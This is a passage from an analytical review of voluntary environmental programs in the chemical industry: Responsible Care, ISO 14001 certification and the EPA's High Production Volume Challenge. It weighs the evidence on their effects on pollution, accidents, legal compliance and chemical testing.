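King and Lenox studied 3,606 chemical plants belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. In 1990, 130 of those firms, or about 9%, took part in Responsible Care, but they were large and owned roughly a third of the plants. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's working paper, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, uses a later sample of chemical plants, in which the average member plant released about seven times as much toxicity-weighted air pollution as the average non-member plant. Their rounded averages imply that members accounted for something like four fifths of that pollution, so a code that improved members' conduct even slightly would have mattered.

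To compare plants of different kinds, King and Lenox first weighted releases of 246 chemicals by toxicity, using the thresholds at which the EPA requires companies to report a spill, so that a pound of arsenic counts as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. Then they estimated how much a plant with a given number of employees would normally release, for each narrow branch of the industry and each year. A plant's score was its actual releases minus its expected releases, so a high score meant that it polluted more than expected. A firm's score was the average for its plants, weighted by plant size.

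Members were larger than other chemical firms, concentrated more on chemicals and were better known. King and Lenox measured how well known firms were by asking business students which names and brands they recognised. Members also operated in dirtier branches of the industry and polluted more than expected for their size and branch.

The timing makes adverse selection a doubtful explanation for this last finding. The association was more than a century old when it adopted the code, and existing members had to accept the code or leave. In Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's data, 89% of the observations of member plants come from firms that already belonged in 1988 and 1989. Most members had therefore joined a lobbying organisation that later adopted a code, rather than choosing Responsible Care in order to look clean. King and Lenox also found no sign that dirty firms rushed in or clean ones left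 after 1990. Newcomers were dirtier than firms that stayed out, but they resembled existing members.

### Slower improvement among members

King and Lenox also found that members' scores improved more slowly between 1990 and 1996 than those of comparable non-members. The gap was statistically significant but small, at about a tenth of the normal spread in firms' yearly changes. Since each score is relative to the rest of the branch, a member could cut its releases every year and still fall behind.

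The result weakened when King and Lenox compared each firm only with itself over time, which controls for lasting differences between firms that the data miss. Members still did worse, but the difference was no longer significant. This test has little data, because it can estimate the effect of membership only from the few firms that joined or left after 1990. They are therefore more confident that the program did not speed up members' progress than that it slowed it.

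The before-and-after comparison is more informative. From 1987 to 1989, association members cut their toxicity-weighted releases at about the same rate as other firms. After 1990, the yearly rate of reduction rose by about 11 percentage points among non-members but only about 2 points among members. The whole industry's releases fell by nearly 50% over the period, so members were improving, but only slightly faster than before they had a code.

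King and Lenox attribute this to the lack of sanctions, which left members free to shirk. After an accident, a firm could point to its membership as proof that it followed accepted practice, whether or not it had cleaned up. They argue that the industry had set out to protect its shared reputation, which a trade association can improve by changing public opinion, even if pollution stays the same. Their counterexample is the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, the American nuclear operators' own safety body. It twice gave the government regulator its assessment of a plant, and in one case the regulator ordered a shutdown.

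The data fit shirking better than opportunistic joining, but they do not prove it. King and Lenox note that members may instead have reported their releases more carefully, which would have made them look dirtier in 1990, or that the program may have done more for non-members by turning public attention on them. For most years, King and Lenox also had to estimate a plant's workforce, their measure of its size, from the change in output that it reported to the Toxics Release Inventory. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger consider those reported changes unreliable because plants whose output fell by 20% might report 0.8, 8 or 80.

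Some evidence suggests that the industry's shared reputation recovered. Barnett and King's *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* found that an accident at one chemical firm harmed others more after a major industry crisis, and that this harm shrank once the program existed. Fading memories of the crisis could also explain the decline. If the program was responsible, it helped the industry's reputation recover, as its founders wanted, without a matching fall in members' pollution, which is close to greenwashing.

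### A correction for self-selection

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger needed a factor that influenced whether a firm joined but did not directly affect a plant's pollution, so they used the circumstances of the firm's other plants. Suppose local regulators press Dow to clean up a plant in New Jersey. Responsible Care then costs Dow less, because it has to make some of the cuts anyway, and Dow is more likely to belong. A Dow plant in Louisiana is therefore more likely to be owned by a member, although nothing about its own situation has changed. For firms with a single plant, they used whether the firm had belonged to the association before the code existed and how common membership was in its branch of the industry.

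The version of the study published in 2013 covers 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 firms from 1988 to 2001. Responsible Care membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% relative to comparable plants of non-members, and its pollution relative to plant size by 15.1%. Plants overall were cutting pollution by about 4% a year, so the 15.9% increase was equivalent to losing about four years of normal reductions.

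The earlier working paper's results were much less certain. It covered 2,735 plants and measured pollution intensity, meaning air pollution per employee. Its main estimate was an increase of about 5%, which was not statistically significant, with a plausible range from a 2% cut to a 12% rise. The 7–9% increase highlighted in its abstract appeared only in separate estimates for different periods, and was significant only by a lenient test. The published study has 543 more plants and a different headline measure, total pollution. The change of measure cannot explain the whole difference in results, because the estimate for intensity also grew.

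The estimate tripled between drafts, so its size should not carry much weight. The method also assumes that a firm's success in cutting pollution at one plant does not make cuts easier at its other plants, an odd assumption for a program meant to spread good practice. Statistical tests did not reject the assumption, but they cannot prove it. Without the correction, members' pollution per employee was about 20% higher than that of similar non-members, so most of the apparent harm in the working paper was due to which firms belonged.

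Neither version showed that members cut pollution more than others. Even in the working paper's most favourable case, the program lowered members' pollution intensity by only 2%. For individual plants, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger found a significant reduction in only about 1% of members' observations. The effect was worst at plants that had been clean to begin with, while some of the dirtiest may have learned from the others. So there is good evidence that Responsible Care failed to reduce toxic releases in the 1990s, but weaker evidence that it increased them.

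### Fewer accidents, perhaps

Accidents may be a better test of Responsible Care than pollution, because the program began amid public anger over a fatal leak. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) examines accidents at 2,963 American chemical plants from 1988 to 2001. It estimates that membership prevented 2.99 accidents a year per 100 plants, a fall of 69.3%, and reduced accidents involving a failure in the chemical process or a breach of rules related to the codes by 85.9%.

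The raw accident rate, however, was higher for members than for non-members. In the slides *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran count accidents that killed at least one person or put three in hospital. Members had 1.59 a year per 100 plants and non-members had 1.12. The large estimated benefit therefore depends on the claim that members' plants were far more dangerous to start with, and would have had 4.31 accidents per 100 plants without the program.

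That is hard to believe, especially because the slides show the model predicting, without the program, 6.70 accidents per 100 member plants linked to the codes or to process failures, but only 4.31 accidents of all kinds. The estimates are also based on 304 accidents in total and pass only a lenient test of significance. When Finger and Gamper-Rabindran instead matched members with similar non-members, the estimated benefit fell to 0.66 fewer accidents per 100 plants. Relative to members' actual rate, that is a cut of a little under 30%, which is more plausible and would still be worthwhile.

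A code on safety may achieve more than one on emissions because accidents are expensive for the company and endanger the workers who would have to follow the new procedures. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran argue that prevention often needs management's attention more than new equipment, and an annual form that the chief executive must sign may secure that attention. Cutting toxic releases usually takes capital spending, and the company earns little by reducing a pollutant that the law does not limit.

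The benefit may not have lasted. Li and colleagues ran a similar model on data from 1995 to 2010 and found no significant reduction in accidents among members. Either the program helped only in its early years or, as they also suggest, the rest of the industry caught up.

### Outside audits from 2005

In 2002 the association announced that members would have to adopt a formal management system and have it certified by a third party. Regulation had caught up with the original codes, and some companies had begun to distance themselves from the program. Customers were also asking for more. In 1999 Ford and General Motors had told their main suppliers to obtain ISO 14001 certification, and Ford doubted that the association's own reviews were a fair substitute.

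Under the new rules, accredited auditing firms inspect a member's headquarters and a sample of its plants. Members can certify to the association's own standard or to one that combines it with ISO 14001. Certification began in earnest in 2005. All members had to complete a first round by the end of 2007, and they must renew every three years. The change addressed King and Lenox's main criticism, that no independent party checked members' compliance.

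*Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and compared the change in Responsible Care members' emissions after 2005 with the change at other chemical plants. It found no discernible difference on average, and the result held under several methods.

A less careful comparison of the data in their 2013 draft could have given a different answer. Average annual air releases fell from about 190,000 pounds before certification to 120,000 afterwards at members' plants, and from 98,000 to 80,000 at non-members' plants. Members made much larger cuts in pounds, but the typical member plant cut no more in percentage terms than the typical non-member plant, so a small number of very large plants probably produced the gap.

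The draft also contains weak evidence that certification took time to work. In 2009 and 2010, members' emissions relative to other plants' were about 20% lower than in 2005. But those were recession years, and the difference could reflect which plants cut production. Data from later years would help settle this.

Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, made the same comparison for safety, using 1,136 facilities from 1996 to 2010. Certification had no significant effect on the frequency or severity of accidents.

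One explanation for these results is that the auditors certified only a company's management system, and the company still chose its own goals. The prospect of an audit may also have driven some of the worst performers out of the association, which would have made its label more trustworthy without any change at the plants that stayed. The studies may miss this benefit. The 2013 draft, for instance, left out plants that moved in or out of the program and counted only certified firms as members.

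### The industry's own figures

The industry defends the program by pointing to what members have achieved since they joined. In Canada, where external verification began in 1994, Moffet and colleagues report that members cut their total emissions, excluding carbon dioxide, by 63% between 1992 and 1999 while output grew. They credit the program with helping all members improve, not only the leaders, but they also list other causes, including mandatory pollution reporting and legal limits on ozone-depleting chemicals. The association's members had more than 90% of the country's chemical manufacturing capacity. Such high coverage makes a code more valuable if it works, but it would have been hard to find a comparison group to test whether this one did.

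The most recent American figures come from the American Chemistry Council's *Cutting Emissions and Conserving Resources* (2025), which reports reductions by member companies since 2017.

| Measure | Reduction since 2017 |
|---|---|
| Greenhouse gas intensity | 14% |
| Energy intensity | 5% |
| Sulfur oxide intensity | 39% |
| Nitrogen oxide intensity | 15% |
| Hazardous air pollutants | 6% |

Four of the five figures are intensities (emissions or energy use relative to output), so they do not show whether total emissions fell. If greenhouse gas intensity dropped by 14% while output rose by 20%, total emissions would have risen by about 3%. Only the 6% cut in hazardous air pollutants is stated as an absolute reduction, and it averages about 1% a year.

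These numbers don't show whether the program works, because cheaper natural gas, newer equipment and binding air-quality rules would lower members' emissions with or without a code. The council gives no figures for chemical companies outside its membership, although comparing emissions of hazardous air pollutants would not be difficult. Many non-members have to report the same chemicals to the Toxics Release Inventory, and the 2019 study shows how to use those reports.

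## ISO 14001 environmental certification

When Responsible Care members had to hire outside auditors, they could choose a certificate that combined their association's standard with ISO 14001. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO), a Geneva-based federation of national standards bodies, first published ISO 14001 in 1996. The standard is open to any organisation in any country, including organisations exempt from environmental law. For most firms it goes beyond what the law requires, but in countries with few environmental laws it can also fill legal gaps.

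### What the auditor checks

The fourth edition of the standard, ISO's *Environmental management systems* (2026), replaced the 2015 edition in April 2026. It requires top management to adopt an environmental policy. The organisation must then work out how its activities affect the environment and which laws apply to it, set objectives, measure its progress, check whether it is obeying the law and correct any problems. Managers review the results and repeat the process.

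ISO 14001 "does not state specific environmental performance criteria", and ISO acknowledges that two organisations doing similar work can both conform even if their goals and technology differ. For example, the managers of a factory that paints metal parts might identify solvent vapour as their main problem, aim to use 5% less solvent within a year, record consumption every month and look for the cause if it does not fall. An outside auditor would check that they had taken these steps but would not compare the factory's vapour with a competitor's, and the factory could also have passed with a target of 1%.

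The commitment to obey the law is also about process. Potoski and Prakash point out in *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance* that a firm does not have to show that its legal compliance has improved in order to keep its certificate. It has to commit itself to compliance, and a working management system counts as evidence of that commitment. The commitment covers the laws that already apply to the firm, so a plant in a country with lax limits commits itself only to those limits.

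An organisation may follow ISO 14001 and declare its own conformity, but it needs an independent audit to be certified. According to ISO, certified organisations usually have a surveillance audit every year and a full recertification every three years. The European Union's own scheme, EMAS, is stricter because members must publish an environmental statement and have an outsider validate their system. ISO has since applied the management-system approach to artificial intelligence in ISO/IEC 42001.

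### How many certificates exist

GlobalSTD's *ISO Survey 2024* (2025) reports 676,232 valid certificates covering 1,176,389 sites. China has 381,019 of them, or 56%, and the United States has 5,343, less than 1%. All the certificates are for the 2015 edition. Holders have until 30 April 2029 to move to the new one, according to the certification company SGS.

The count rose 28% from 529,853 in 2022. It is more than double the 2023 count of 300,410, but most of that growth is not real. Umweltbundesamt's *Weltweite Anzahl an ISO 14001 Zertifikaten* (2025), a yearly series from the German environment agency, notes that China's accreditation body did not take part in the 2023 survey. Certification bodies report to the survey voluntarily, and ISO warns that changes in participation can distort the results, especially for single countries.

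These numbers do not usefully measure uptake, because every organisation in the world is eligible for certification. They also do not measure coverage, because a certificate may belong to a steelworks or an office. Among the large American air polluters that Potoski and Prakash studied, 4% had a certificate by the end of 2001.

### Why firms pay for a certificate

ISO 14001 certification is expensive, although the standard sets no limits on pollution. Potoski and Prakash cite an initial cost of $25,000 to more than $100,000 per facility, and an EPA official told them that large facilities spent about $1 million on average. A firm could run the same management system without paying for the certificate.

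Their explanation draws on the economic theory of clubs, which James Buchanan set out in 1965. A club provides a benefit that members can share without using it up, and it can exclude outsiders from that benefit. Here the benefit is a shared reputation. A plant that improves its environmental management on its own has to convince regulators, neighbours and customers one by one, because they cannot see most of what it does. A certified plant can rely on a name they already recognise. If that name is worth more than the cost of meeting the standard, firms will do work they would not otherwise have done.

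According to the theory, a club can fail when members shirk and damage the reputation they all share, which is why the audits matter. It can also fail by growing too large, because a certificate that every firm holds no longer distinguishes any of them.

Potoski and Prakash interviewed three managers of certified plants and nine environmental regulators. Only one manager described the certificate as a signal to consumers. Another said the local newspaper had covered it favourably but had given more prominence to an earlier pollution award. As with 33/50, consumers seem to have mattered little. The regulators took the certificate more seriously. One called ISO 14001 the "gold standard" among programs of its kind, but added that very few regulators would give certified plants an automatic pass.

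#### Customers and exports

Other firms are a more important audience for certification. King, Lenox and Terlaak (2005), in *The Strategic Use of Decentralized Institutions*, propose that firms certify to reassure trading partners who lack information about them or fear that they will behave opportunistically. For example, a buyer on another continent can ask for a certificate when it cannot easily visit a supplier's plant.

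Some buyers require their suppliers to obtain ISO 14001 certification, as Ford and General Motors did, and such requirements can spread further down the supply chain. Arimura and colleagues (2011) found that certified firms were more likely to assess their own suppliers' environmental performance and to require specific measures from them. If a parts maker depends on one large customer that requires certification, certification is voluntary only in name. American chemical distributors were in much the same position when manufacturers began to audit them under Responsible Care.

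If foreign buyers want certificates, exporters should be more likely to have them, and many researchers have tested this. Liston-Heyes and Heyes (2021), in *Is there evidence for export-led adoption of ISO 14001?*, combined 20 years of published studies using meta-regression, which treats each published estimate as one data point and looks for what explains the differences between them. They found substantial publication bias, the tendency of journals or researchers to favour significant results, which makes the published average exaggerate the true effect. After they corrected for it, exporting still made firms more likely to certify. The finding is therefore fairly secure, but any single study of exporters probably overstates the effect.

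#### Regulators and neighbours

Firms under closer official scrutiny also certify more often. Potoski and Prakash estimate that a plant with many inspections in 1995 and 1996 had a 2.6% chance of certifying by 2001, compared with 1.9% for a plant with few. Plants in states with stricter rules on hazardous air pollutants were more likely to certify. The education of people living nearby made a larger difference, raising the probability from 1.6% to 3.0%. Enforcement actions had no clear effect, although they had strongly predicted joining 33/50.

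A firm's reasons may also depend on when it joins. Delmas and Montes Sancho (2011) ask whether the factors behind adoption change as a standard spreads. Late adopters might want the certificate mainly because their competitors have one. In *Adoption and outcomes of ISO 14001*, a review of 94 papers, Boiral, Guillaumie and colleagues (2017) cite four studies in which early adopters put the standard into practice more thoroughly than late ones, and three in which adopting early made no difference to performance or commitment. The results of the four studies resemble what Bi and Khanna found in 33/50, where only plants that joined in the first year cut their releases faster.

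### Better compliance with clean air law

The best-known evidence for ISO 14001 concerns legal compliance. Potoski and Prakash studied 3,709 American facilities that were major sources of air pollution under federal law, 151 of which were certified by December 2001. They calculated the share of months in 2000 and 2001 in which regulators listed each facility as out of compliance, either for a pollutant or for the procedures in its operating permit. Regulators usually assign this status only after a warning and several further steps.

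Certified facilities were out of compliance 11.4% of the time and uncertified ones 12.5%, a small raw difference of about four days a year. Even that difference is uncertain, because the paper's summary table gives 11.4% as the average for all 3,709 facilities, which is hard to reconcile with 12.5% for the 96% that had no certificate.

Potoski and Prakash then corrected for self-selection by modelling each facility's decision to certify from its size, inspections, earlier compliance, state laws and neighbourhood. To separate that decision from compliance, they used each facility's toxic emissions in 1995 and 1996, which they assumed affected whether it certified but not whether it later broke the rules. They argue that clean air law mostly prescribes equipment and paperwork rather than amounts of pollution. The assumption is questionable, because a plant with more emissions may have more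 equipment and permits, and so more ways to break the rules, but the result did not depend on it.

After the correction, certification reduced time out of compliance by 7.7 percentage points, which Potoski and Prakash describe as about 25 days a year. This is seven times the raw gap. It implies that without their certificates, the certified plants would have broken the rules about 19% of the time, far more than the plants around them. There is some evidence that they were worse to begin with, since plants with middling records were more likely to certify than those with perfect or very bad ones. But the estimate is imprecise, with a plausible range of about 1 to 14 points, or 4 to 52 days, so the evidence that certification helped is much stronger than the evidence for the 25-day figure.

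Potoski and Prakash suggest that the audits deter deliberate violations, and that a management system helps firms that break rules out of ignorance because staff have to find out what the law requires. They have no direct evidence for either explanation. They also did not know which other voluntary programs the facilities had joined, so those programs may account for some of the effect.

The ignorance explanation could account for the contrast with Responsible Care, where Vidovic and colleagues found that certification made no difference to emissions. A management system can ensure that a plant files its reports and services its equipment on time, which improves its legal record, without reducing its legally permitted emissions.

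### Mixed results on emissions

Studies that measure pollution directly are less favourable. *Greener standards, cleaner production?* (2025) tabulates earlier studies that used quantitative measures of environmental impact. The largest, by King and colleagues, covered 7,899 American manufacturing facilities from 1995 to 2001. It compared each facility's toxicity-weighted releases with the amount predicted for it, much as King and Lenox had done for Responsible Care, and found no significant link between certification and better performance. This result suggests that buyers cannot rely on a certificate as a sign of low pollution, though it may still show that the supplier has a management system.

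Several smaller studies comparing certified and uncertified firms in Spain (126 companies), Sweden (116) and South Korea (74) also found no effect. They used simple two-group tests and did not control for size or industry. Such small samples can easily miss a modest improvement, so they are weak evidence that certification does nothing. Some favourable results have weaknesses too. One American study found that 75% of 264 plants had cut their toxic emissions after certifying, but it had no uncertified plants for comparison, and American industry as a whole was cutting its releases at the time.

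Better-designed studies have found environmental improvements. Russo (2009) followed 242 American electronics plants from 1996 to 2001 and found lower toxic emissions at certified plants. The difference was larger for plants that had operated under the standard longer. Nishitani and colleagues (2012) also found reductions in emissions among 500 Japanese manufacturers from 2002 to 2008. Jeong and Lee (2022), the most detailed of these studies, covered 2,690 South Korean plants over 14 years and found that certified plants emitted less pollution but used more energy per unit of output, because they ran more pollution-control equipment. Members of 33/50 had also relied more on treating waste than on preventing it.

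### Certificates without implementation

An average effect near zero could mean that certification does nothing for anyone, or that some firms implement the standard while others only obtain the certificate. Aravind and Christmann (2011), among others, argue for the second explanation. They compared the toxic emissions of 72 American facilities and found no significant difference between certified and uncertified ones. They distinguish symbolic adopters from substantive ones and argue that only substantive adopters make the standard part of daily work and gain its environmental benefits.

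Symbolic adoption is possible because certification can consist mainly of verifying documents, as it did in several studies cited by Boiral and colleagues. A company can update its manuals and records before each audit and otherwise work as it did before. Eleven of the 94 papers in their review reported such superficial adoption, usually by firms that wanted the certificate for commercial reasons or for their image. A firm that advertises a certificate obtained this way is greenwashing, even though an independent auditor has confirmed that it met the formal conditions.

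It is unclear whether outside pressure makes superficial adoption more or less likely. Some of the studies that Boiral and colleagues review found that firms under stronger pressure implemented the standard more fully, while others found the opposite. Support from managers and a firm's own reasons for adopting seem to matter more. This is a problem for spreading the standard through supply chains, because customers can require suppliers to get certified much more easily than they can make them committed to the standard.

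### A warning about the research itself

Boiral and colleagues began with 2,796 papers published between 1996 and 2015 and kept the 94 that met their criteria for relevance and method. For each outcome, they counted how many papers found an improvement.

| Outcome | Papers | Share finding an improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance with the law | 14 | 100% |
| Energy and resource use | 13 | 92% |
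| Image and outside relations | 22 | 91% |
| Waste | 19 | 84% |
| Air pollution | 16 | 63% |
| Water pollution | 6 | 33% |

Boiral and colleagues advise caution about these seemingly encouraging results. In 81% of the papers, researchers measured environmental impact by people's perceptions, most often those of the company's environmental managers. These managers usually run the ISO 14001 system, so they have a reason to describe it as a success. Only 14% of the papers used databases such as the Toxics Release Inventory, and only 17% addressed the risk that respondents would give answers that made them look good. Hardly any researchers asked people outside the company.

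Boiral and colleagues found the research on ISO 14001 repetitive. Most studies survey similar managers with similar questionnaires, which produces what they call "quite predictable and optimistic results". Nearly half of the studies came from the United States, Spain and Canada, which together held less than 8% of certificates in 2013. The reviewers doubt that more studies of the same kind would settle anything, and call instead for research that uses official data and follows firms over time.

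Counting papers can mislead because reviewers sometimes disagree about what a paper found. Boiral and colleagues list a 2007 study of Quebec paper mills among those that found no improvement in water pollution, but *Greener standards* reports that the study found a significant fall in one of its two measures. *Greener standards* also lists Potoski and Prakash's 2005 paper as a study of emissions, although they measured compliance.

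### Evidence from multinationals

The new analysis in *Greener standards* addresses some of these objections. It follows 512 multinational companies outside the service sector from 2013 to 2022 and measures certification as the share of a company's facilities that have a certificate. The average share was 51%. No facilities were certified at 34% of the companies, and all were certified at 24%. The statistical method accounts for lasting differences between companies and for how heavily each year's energy use depends on the previous year's.

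By these estimates, a company that went from no certified facilities to full certification would use about 16% less energy per unit of output in the same year. It would also emit about 13% less greenhouse gas per unit of energy and get 5.5 percentage points more of its energy from renewable sources. Certification had no significant effect on emissions per unit of non-renewable energy, so companies seem to have bought more renewable power rather than cleaner fossil fuels.

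The paper also emphasises long-term benefits, but its coefficients do not yield a believable estimate of them. In the model, about 97% of a change in energy intensity carries over from one year to the next, so the effect of certification builds up. Dividing the first-year effect by the remaining 3% gives the eventual total, a fall of more than 99% in energy per unit of output, which no manufacturer could achieve. The uncertainty about the carry-over rate is more than half as large as that 3%, so the long-run estimate is also very imprecise. The first-year estimates are more credible, but they depend on figures from public company reports, which firms can select to their advantage, as Kim and Lyon found with the voluntary greenhouse gas registry.

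### What country totals can and cannot show

Potoski and Prakash (2013), in *Do Voluntary Programs Reduce Pollution?*, compared 138 countries from 1991 to 2005. They expected certification to reduce air pollution, which regulators and campaigners can see, more than water pollution. A 1% increase in certificates was associated with a fall of about 0.064% in sulphur dioxide emissions. At that rate, doubling the number of certificates would be associated with a cut of about 4%. They found no significant relationship for water pollution, using data on 72 countries.

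A newer study led by Canada's national standards body, the Standards Council of Canada, reports a stronger link with greenhouse gases. The two-year analysis covered 83 countries from 1999 to 2022. PR Newswire's *New global research highlights significant environmental benefit of ISO 14001* (2026), a press release issued the day the new edition came out, reports that a 1% increase in certificates is associated with a 0.14% fall in greenhouse gas emissions per unit of GDP. It describes the findings as preliminary and the link as a correlation. *ISO 14001 and greenhouse gas emissions* (2026), a summary by the Estonian standards body EVS, goes further and concludes that the standard's benefits now have stronger support than ever. Both standards bodies have an interest in the standard's success.

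A rough calculation suggests the correlation cannot be entirely causal. The number of certificates worldwide rose about 38-fold from 1999 to 2022. If each 1% increase cut emissions per unit of GDP by 0.14%, certification alone would have reduced them by about 40%. That is far too much to attribute to a standard that sets no emission limits and that most firms have not adopted.

Country data also cannot show whether the certified firms were the ones that improved. Suppose a country's economy shifts from cement to electronics. Its electronics exporters obtain certificates because foreign customers ask for them, and its emissions per unit of GDP fall because electronics factories burn less fuel than cement kilns. Certification would rise as emissions per unit of GDP fell, even if no plant had changed its conduct. Conversely, certified plants might improve while growth elsewhere in the economy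 hides the change. Only data on individual firms can separate these cases.

### Firms in weakly regulated countries

The Canadian-led study found the strongest link in high-income countries and better results where governments enforce their rules well. Potoski and Prakash had anticipated something like this in 2005, when they declined to claim that ISO 14001 would still work if binding rules were weaker. They found that inspections helped lead American plants to certify, and the benefit they measured was better compliance with strict laws. This suggests that a promise to obey the law changes little where the law is lax or inspectors rarely visit.

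The certificates do reach such countries, mainly through trade. China is an imperfect test because it has extensive environmental law, but its share of the world's certificates shows how far the standard has spread beyond the countries where researchers have studied it most. Boiral and colleagues cite two studies, from 2004 and 2005, that questioned the professionalism of some Chinese certification firms and described them as unscrupulous and driven by profit. Both predate most of the growth in certification there, and nobody seems to have established whether the problem has improved or worsened. Under the club account, weak audits in one country would also hurt certified firms elsewhere, because they all share the same name.

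Besides asking for the certificate, a European buyer could write a European discharge limit into its contract with a supplier abroad. The supplier's certified system would then have to cover that limit, because ISO defines an organisation's compliance obligations to include commitments it accepts voluntarily, such as those in a contract. The contract would extend a binding standard to a firm outside that standard's scope, and ISO 14001 would only help to monitor compliance.

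The few direct studies from poorer countries have mixed results. Dasgupta, Hettige and Wheeler (2000) found that Mexican plants with management practices similar to those in ISO 14001 reported better compliance with the law. Two studies of the Indian iron and steel industry measured different outcomes. In one, certification reduced carbon dioxide emissions relative to assets at 76 firms between 2006 and 2012. In the other, which covered 82 firms from 2003 to 2017, certification had no significant effect on how efficiently firms spent money on energy.

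## Voluntary testing and reporting of chemicals and nanomaterials

The codes described so far mostly asked firms to go beyond laws that already covered them. Two EPA programs dealt more directly with firms and products outside the scope of existing requirements, asking for safety information that the law required from makers of certain other chemicals. The High Production Volume Challenge, launched in 1998, covered industrial chemicals made in very large amounts. The Nanoscale Materials Stewardship Program, which ran from January 2008 to December 2009, covered engineered materials with structures roughly 1 to 100 nanometres across. The EPA threatened to require testing of chemicals that nobody volunteered for the Challenge, but it made no comparable threat for the nanomaterials program.

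Both programs grew out of the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976. The law requires companies to notify the EPA at least 90 days before making or importing a chemical that is not on the agency's inventory, and the EPA can then restrict the chemical or require tests. Chemicals already on the inventory do not go through this review. To order tests on one of them, the EPA must find that the chemical may pose an unreasonable risk, or that companies make it in large quantities and people or the environment are substantially exposed. The agency must also find that existing data are inadequate and that testing is necessary.

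Denison (2007), in *High Hopes, Low Marks*, calls this a catch-22 because the EPA usually has to make its case before it has any data. In 30 years the agency had obtained tests on about 200 of the tens of thousands of chemicals in use. The GAO, the audit office of Congress, also noted that the law puts the burden of obtaining data on the EPA, and cited the resulting lack of information as one reason for the Challenge.

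### The deal behind the Challenge

Denison worked for the Environmental Defense Fund (EDF), a campaign group that helped start the program and later became its most persistent critic. In 1997 the EDF reported that more than 70% of a sample of high-volume chemicals lacked enough public data for even a basic hazard assessment. It then challenged the heads of the 100 largest American chemical companies to fill the gaps. Some agreed and others refused (Denison and Florini, *Facing the Challenge*, 2003). Studies by the EPA and the chemical industry found an even larger gap. The EPA found a full set of basic data for only 7% of nearly 3,000 chemicals.

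In April 1998 Vice President Al Gore urged the industry to supply the missing data voluntarily and directed the EPA to require any data the industry did not supply. That October the EPA, the EDF and the Chemical Manufacturers Association, which ran Responsible Care, jointly announced the Challenge.

A company or group of companies could "sponsor" a chemical. The sponsor would summarise the existing studies, publish a plan for filling the gaps, allow 120 days for comments and then supply the missing data. The full data set had about 20 items, such as how fast the chemical breaks down in water, how toxic it is to fish and whether it damages genes. These data are enough to decide which chemicals need a closer look, but not to show that a chemical is safe. Sponsors were to finish by the end of 2004, so that all the data would be public in 2005.

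The Challenge was an opt-in code, since it asked the makers of untested chemicals to do roughly what the EPA had required for about 200 others. It was also partly gap-filling, because companies do not have to run tests even on new chemicals before filing notice for review. Companies had reason to join before the EPA wrote a rule, because volunteers could choose their own schedule and group similar chemicals.

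### Many sponsors and late data

The EPA listed 2,782 chemicals that companies had made or imported in amounts of at least a million pounds in 1990. Denison counted 2,164 still within the program's scope in July 2007. Companies had sponsored 1,899 of these, or 88%, and the other 265 were "orphans" with no sponsor. Many firms took part through a consortium, which spread the cost. The EPA's *Status and Future Directions of the High Production Volume Challenge Program*, published in 2004, lists 401 companies and 103 consortia.

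Companies that joined the program did not have to sponsor every chemical they sold. BASF had sponsored 149 by 2004, but Denison and Florini found that 1998 production records listed it for 21 of the orphans, the chemicals no company had sponsored.

The number of orphans, or chemicals without a sponsor, fell from 521 at the end of 2002 to 265 in 2007. Some gained sponsors, but this does not seem to explain much of the fall, because the number of sponsored chemicals on the original list also fell, from 1,923 to 1,899. Over the same period, the number of chemicals that the EPA had removed because companies no longer made them in large amounts rose from about 55 to 327.

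Sponsors did much worse at delivering data than at signing up. They could submit data directly to the EPA or through a parallel international program in which governments reviewed the results. Two and a half years after the deadline, Denison found the following.

| Chemicals on the original list | Direct to the EPA (1,165) | International program (734) | All sponsored (1,899) |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least a first submission | 97% | 52% | 80% |
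| Final data | 54% | 45% | 51% |

The difference in first submissions may reflect the closer public scrutiny of the American program, where the EPA posted each plan for comment. But sponsors in the international program also had to wait for a government to review their drafts, so they were not responsible for all of the delay. The EPA also caused some delay, as it had asked sponsors not to start new tests until the comment period ended, and in July 2007 it had still not commented on the last 31 plans whose comment period was over.

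The quality of the data is harder to judge. Sponsors proposed new tests for fewer than 10% of the required items. For the rest, they used existing studies or estimated values from similar chemicals. For example, if tests show how toxic the shortest and longest molecules in a family are to fish, a sponsor can estimate the toxicity of those in between. The program encouraged this to save money and laboratory animals, but the EPA or the EDF asked for more testing or information on 336 of the 404 plans they reviewed. The EDF also graded each plan, and the average grade fell from 3.4 out of 4 in 2001 to 1.8 in 2006. These grades are one interested party's judgement of first drafts that many sponsors later revised.

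Denison reports that the American Chemistry Council, the association's new name, publicly claimed complete data for more than 2,200 chemicals. Denison counted about 1,200, including chemicals that companies had added to the original list, and the EPA had barely begun to check their data. Claiming a thousand unfinished sets of data as complete is a clear case of greenwashing, although many of the individual sponsors had done what they promised.

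### What the Challenge added

The Challenge still made a great deal of information public. The EPA calculated that 59% of the about 11,600 existing studies that sponsors had submitted by 2004 had not been publicly available before. Companies had evidently tested many of their chemicals without publishing the results. They would probably not have published them without the Challenge, since the National Academy of Sciences had pointed out the lack of public data in 1984 and the gap was still about as large in 1997. The Challenge therefore probably had a large additional effect on publication and a much smaller one on new testing.

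By 2002 companies were making hundreds more chemicals in amounts above a million pounds a year. In 2005 the industry's associations announced their own program for 574 of these, outside the deal with the EPA. By July 2007, a year and a half after the deadline for joining, companies had sponsored 231 of them (40%) and published none of the data. Uptake was less than half as high as in the Challenge, though the industry and the request were much the same. Possible reasons are that the new program had no threat behind it, that public attention had moved on, and that companies had seen how little happened to those that ignored the Challenge.

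### How far the EPA carried out its threat

In December 2000 the EPA proposed a rule requiring tests on 37 chemicals that had no sponsor. Within two years, 12 of them had sponsors. This suggests that naming the chemicals prompted companies to sponsor them, though some might have done so anyway. Companies that signed up after the proposal had to submit complete studies, while earlier sponsors could submit summaries, so there was a small penalty for waiting.

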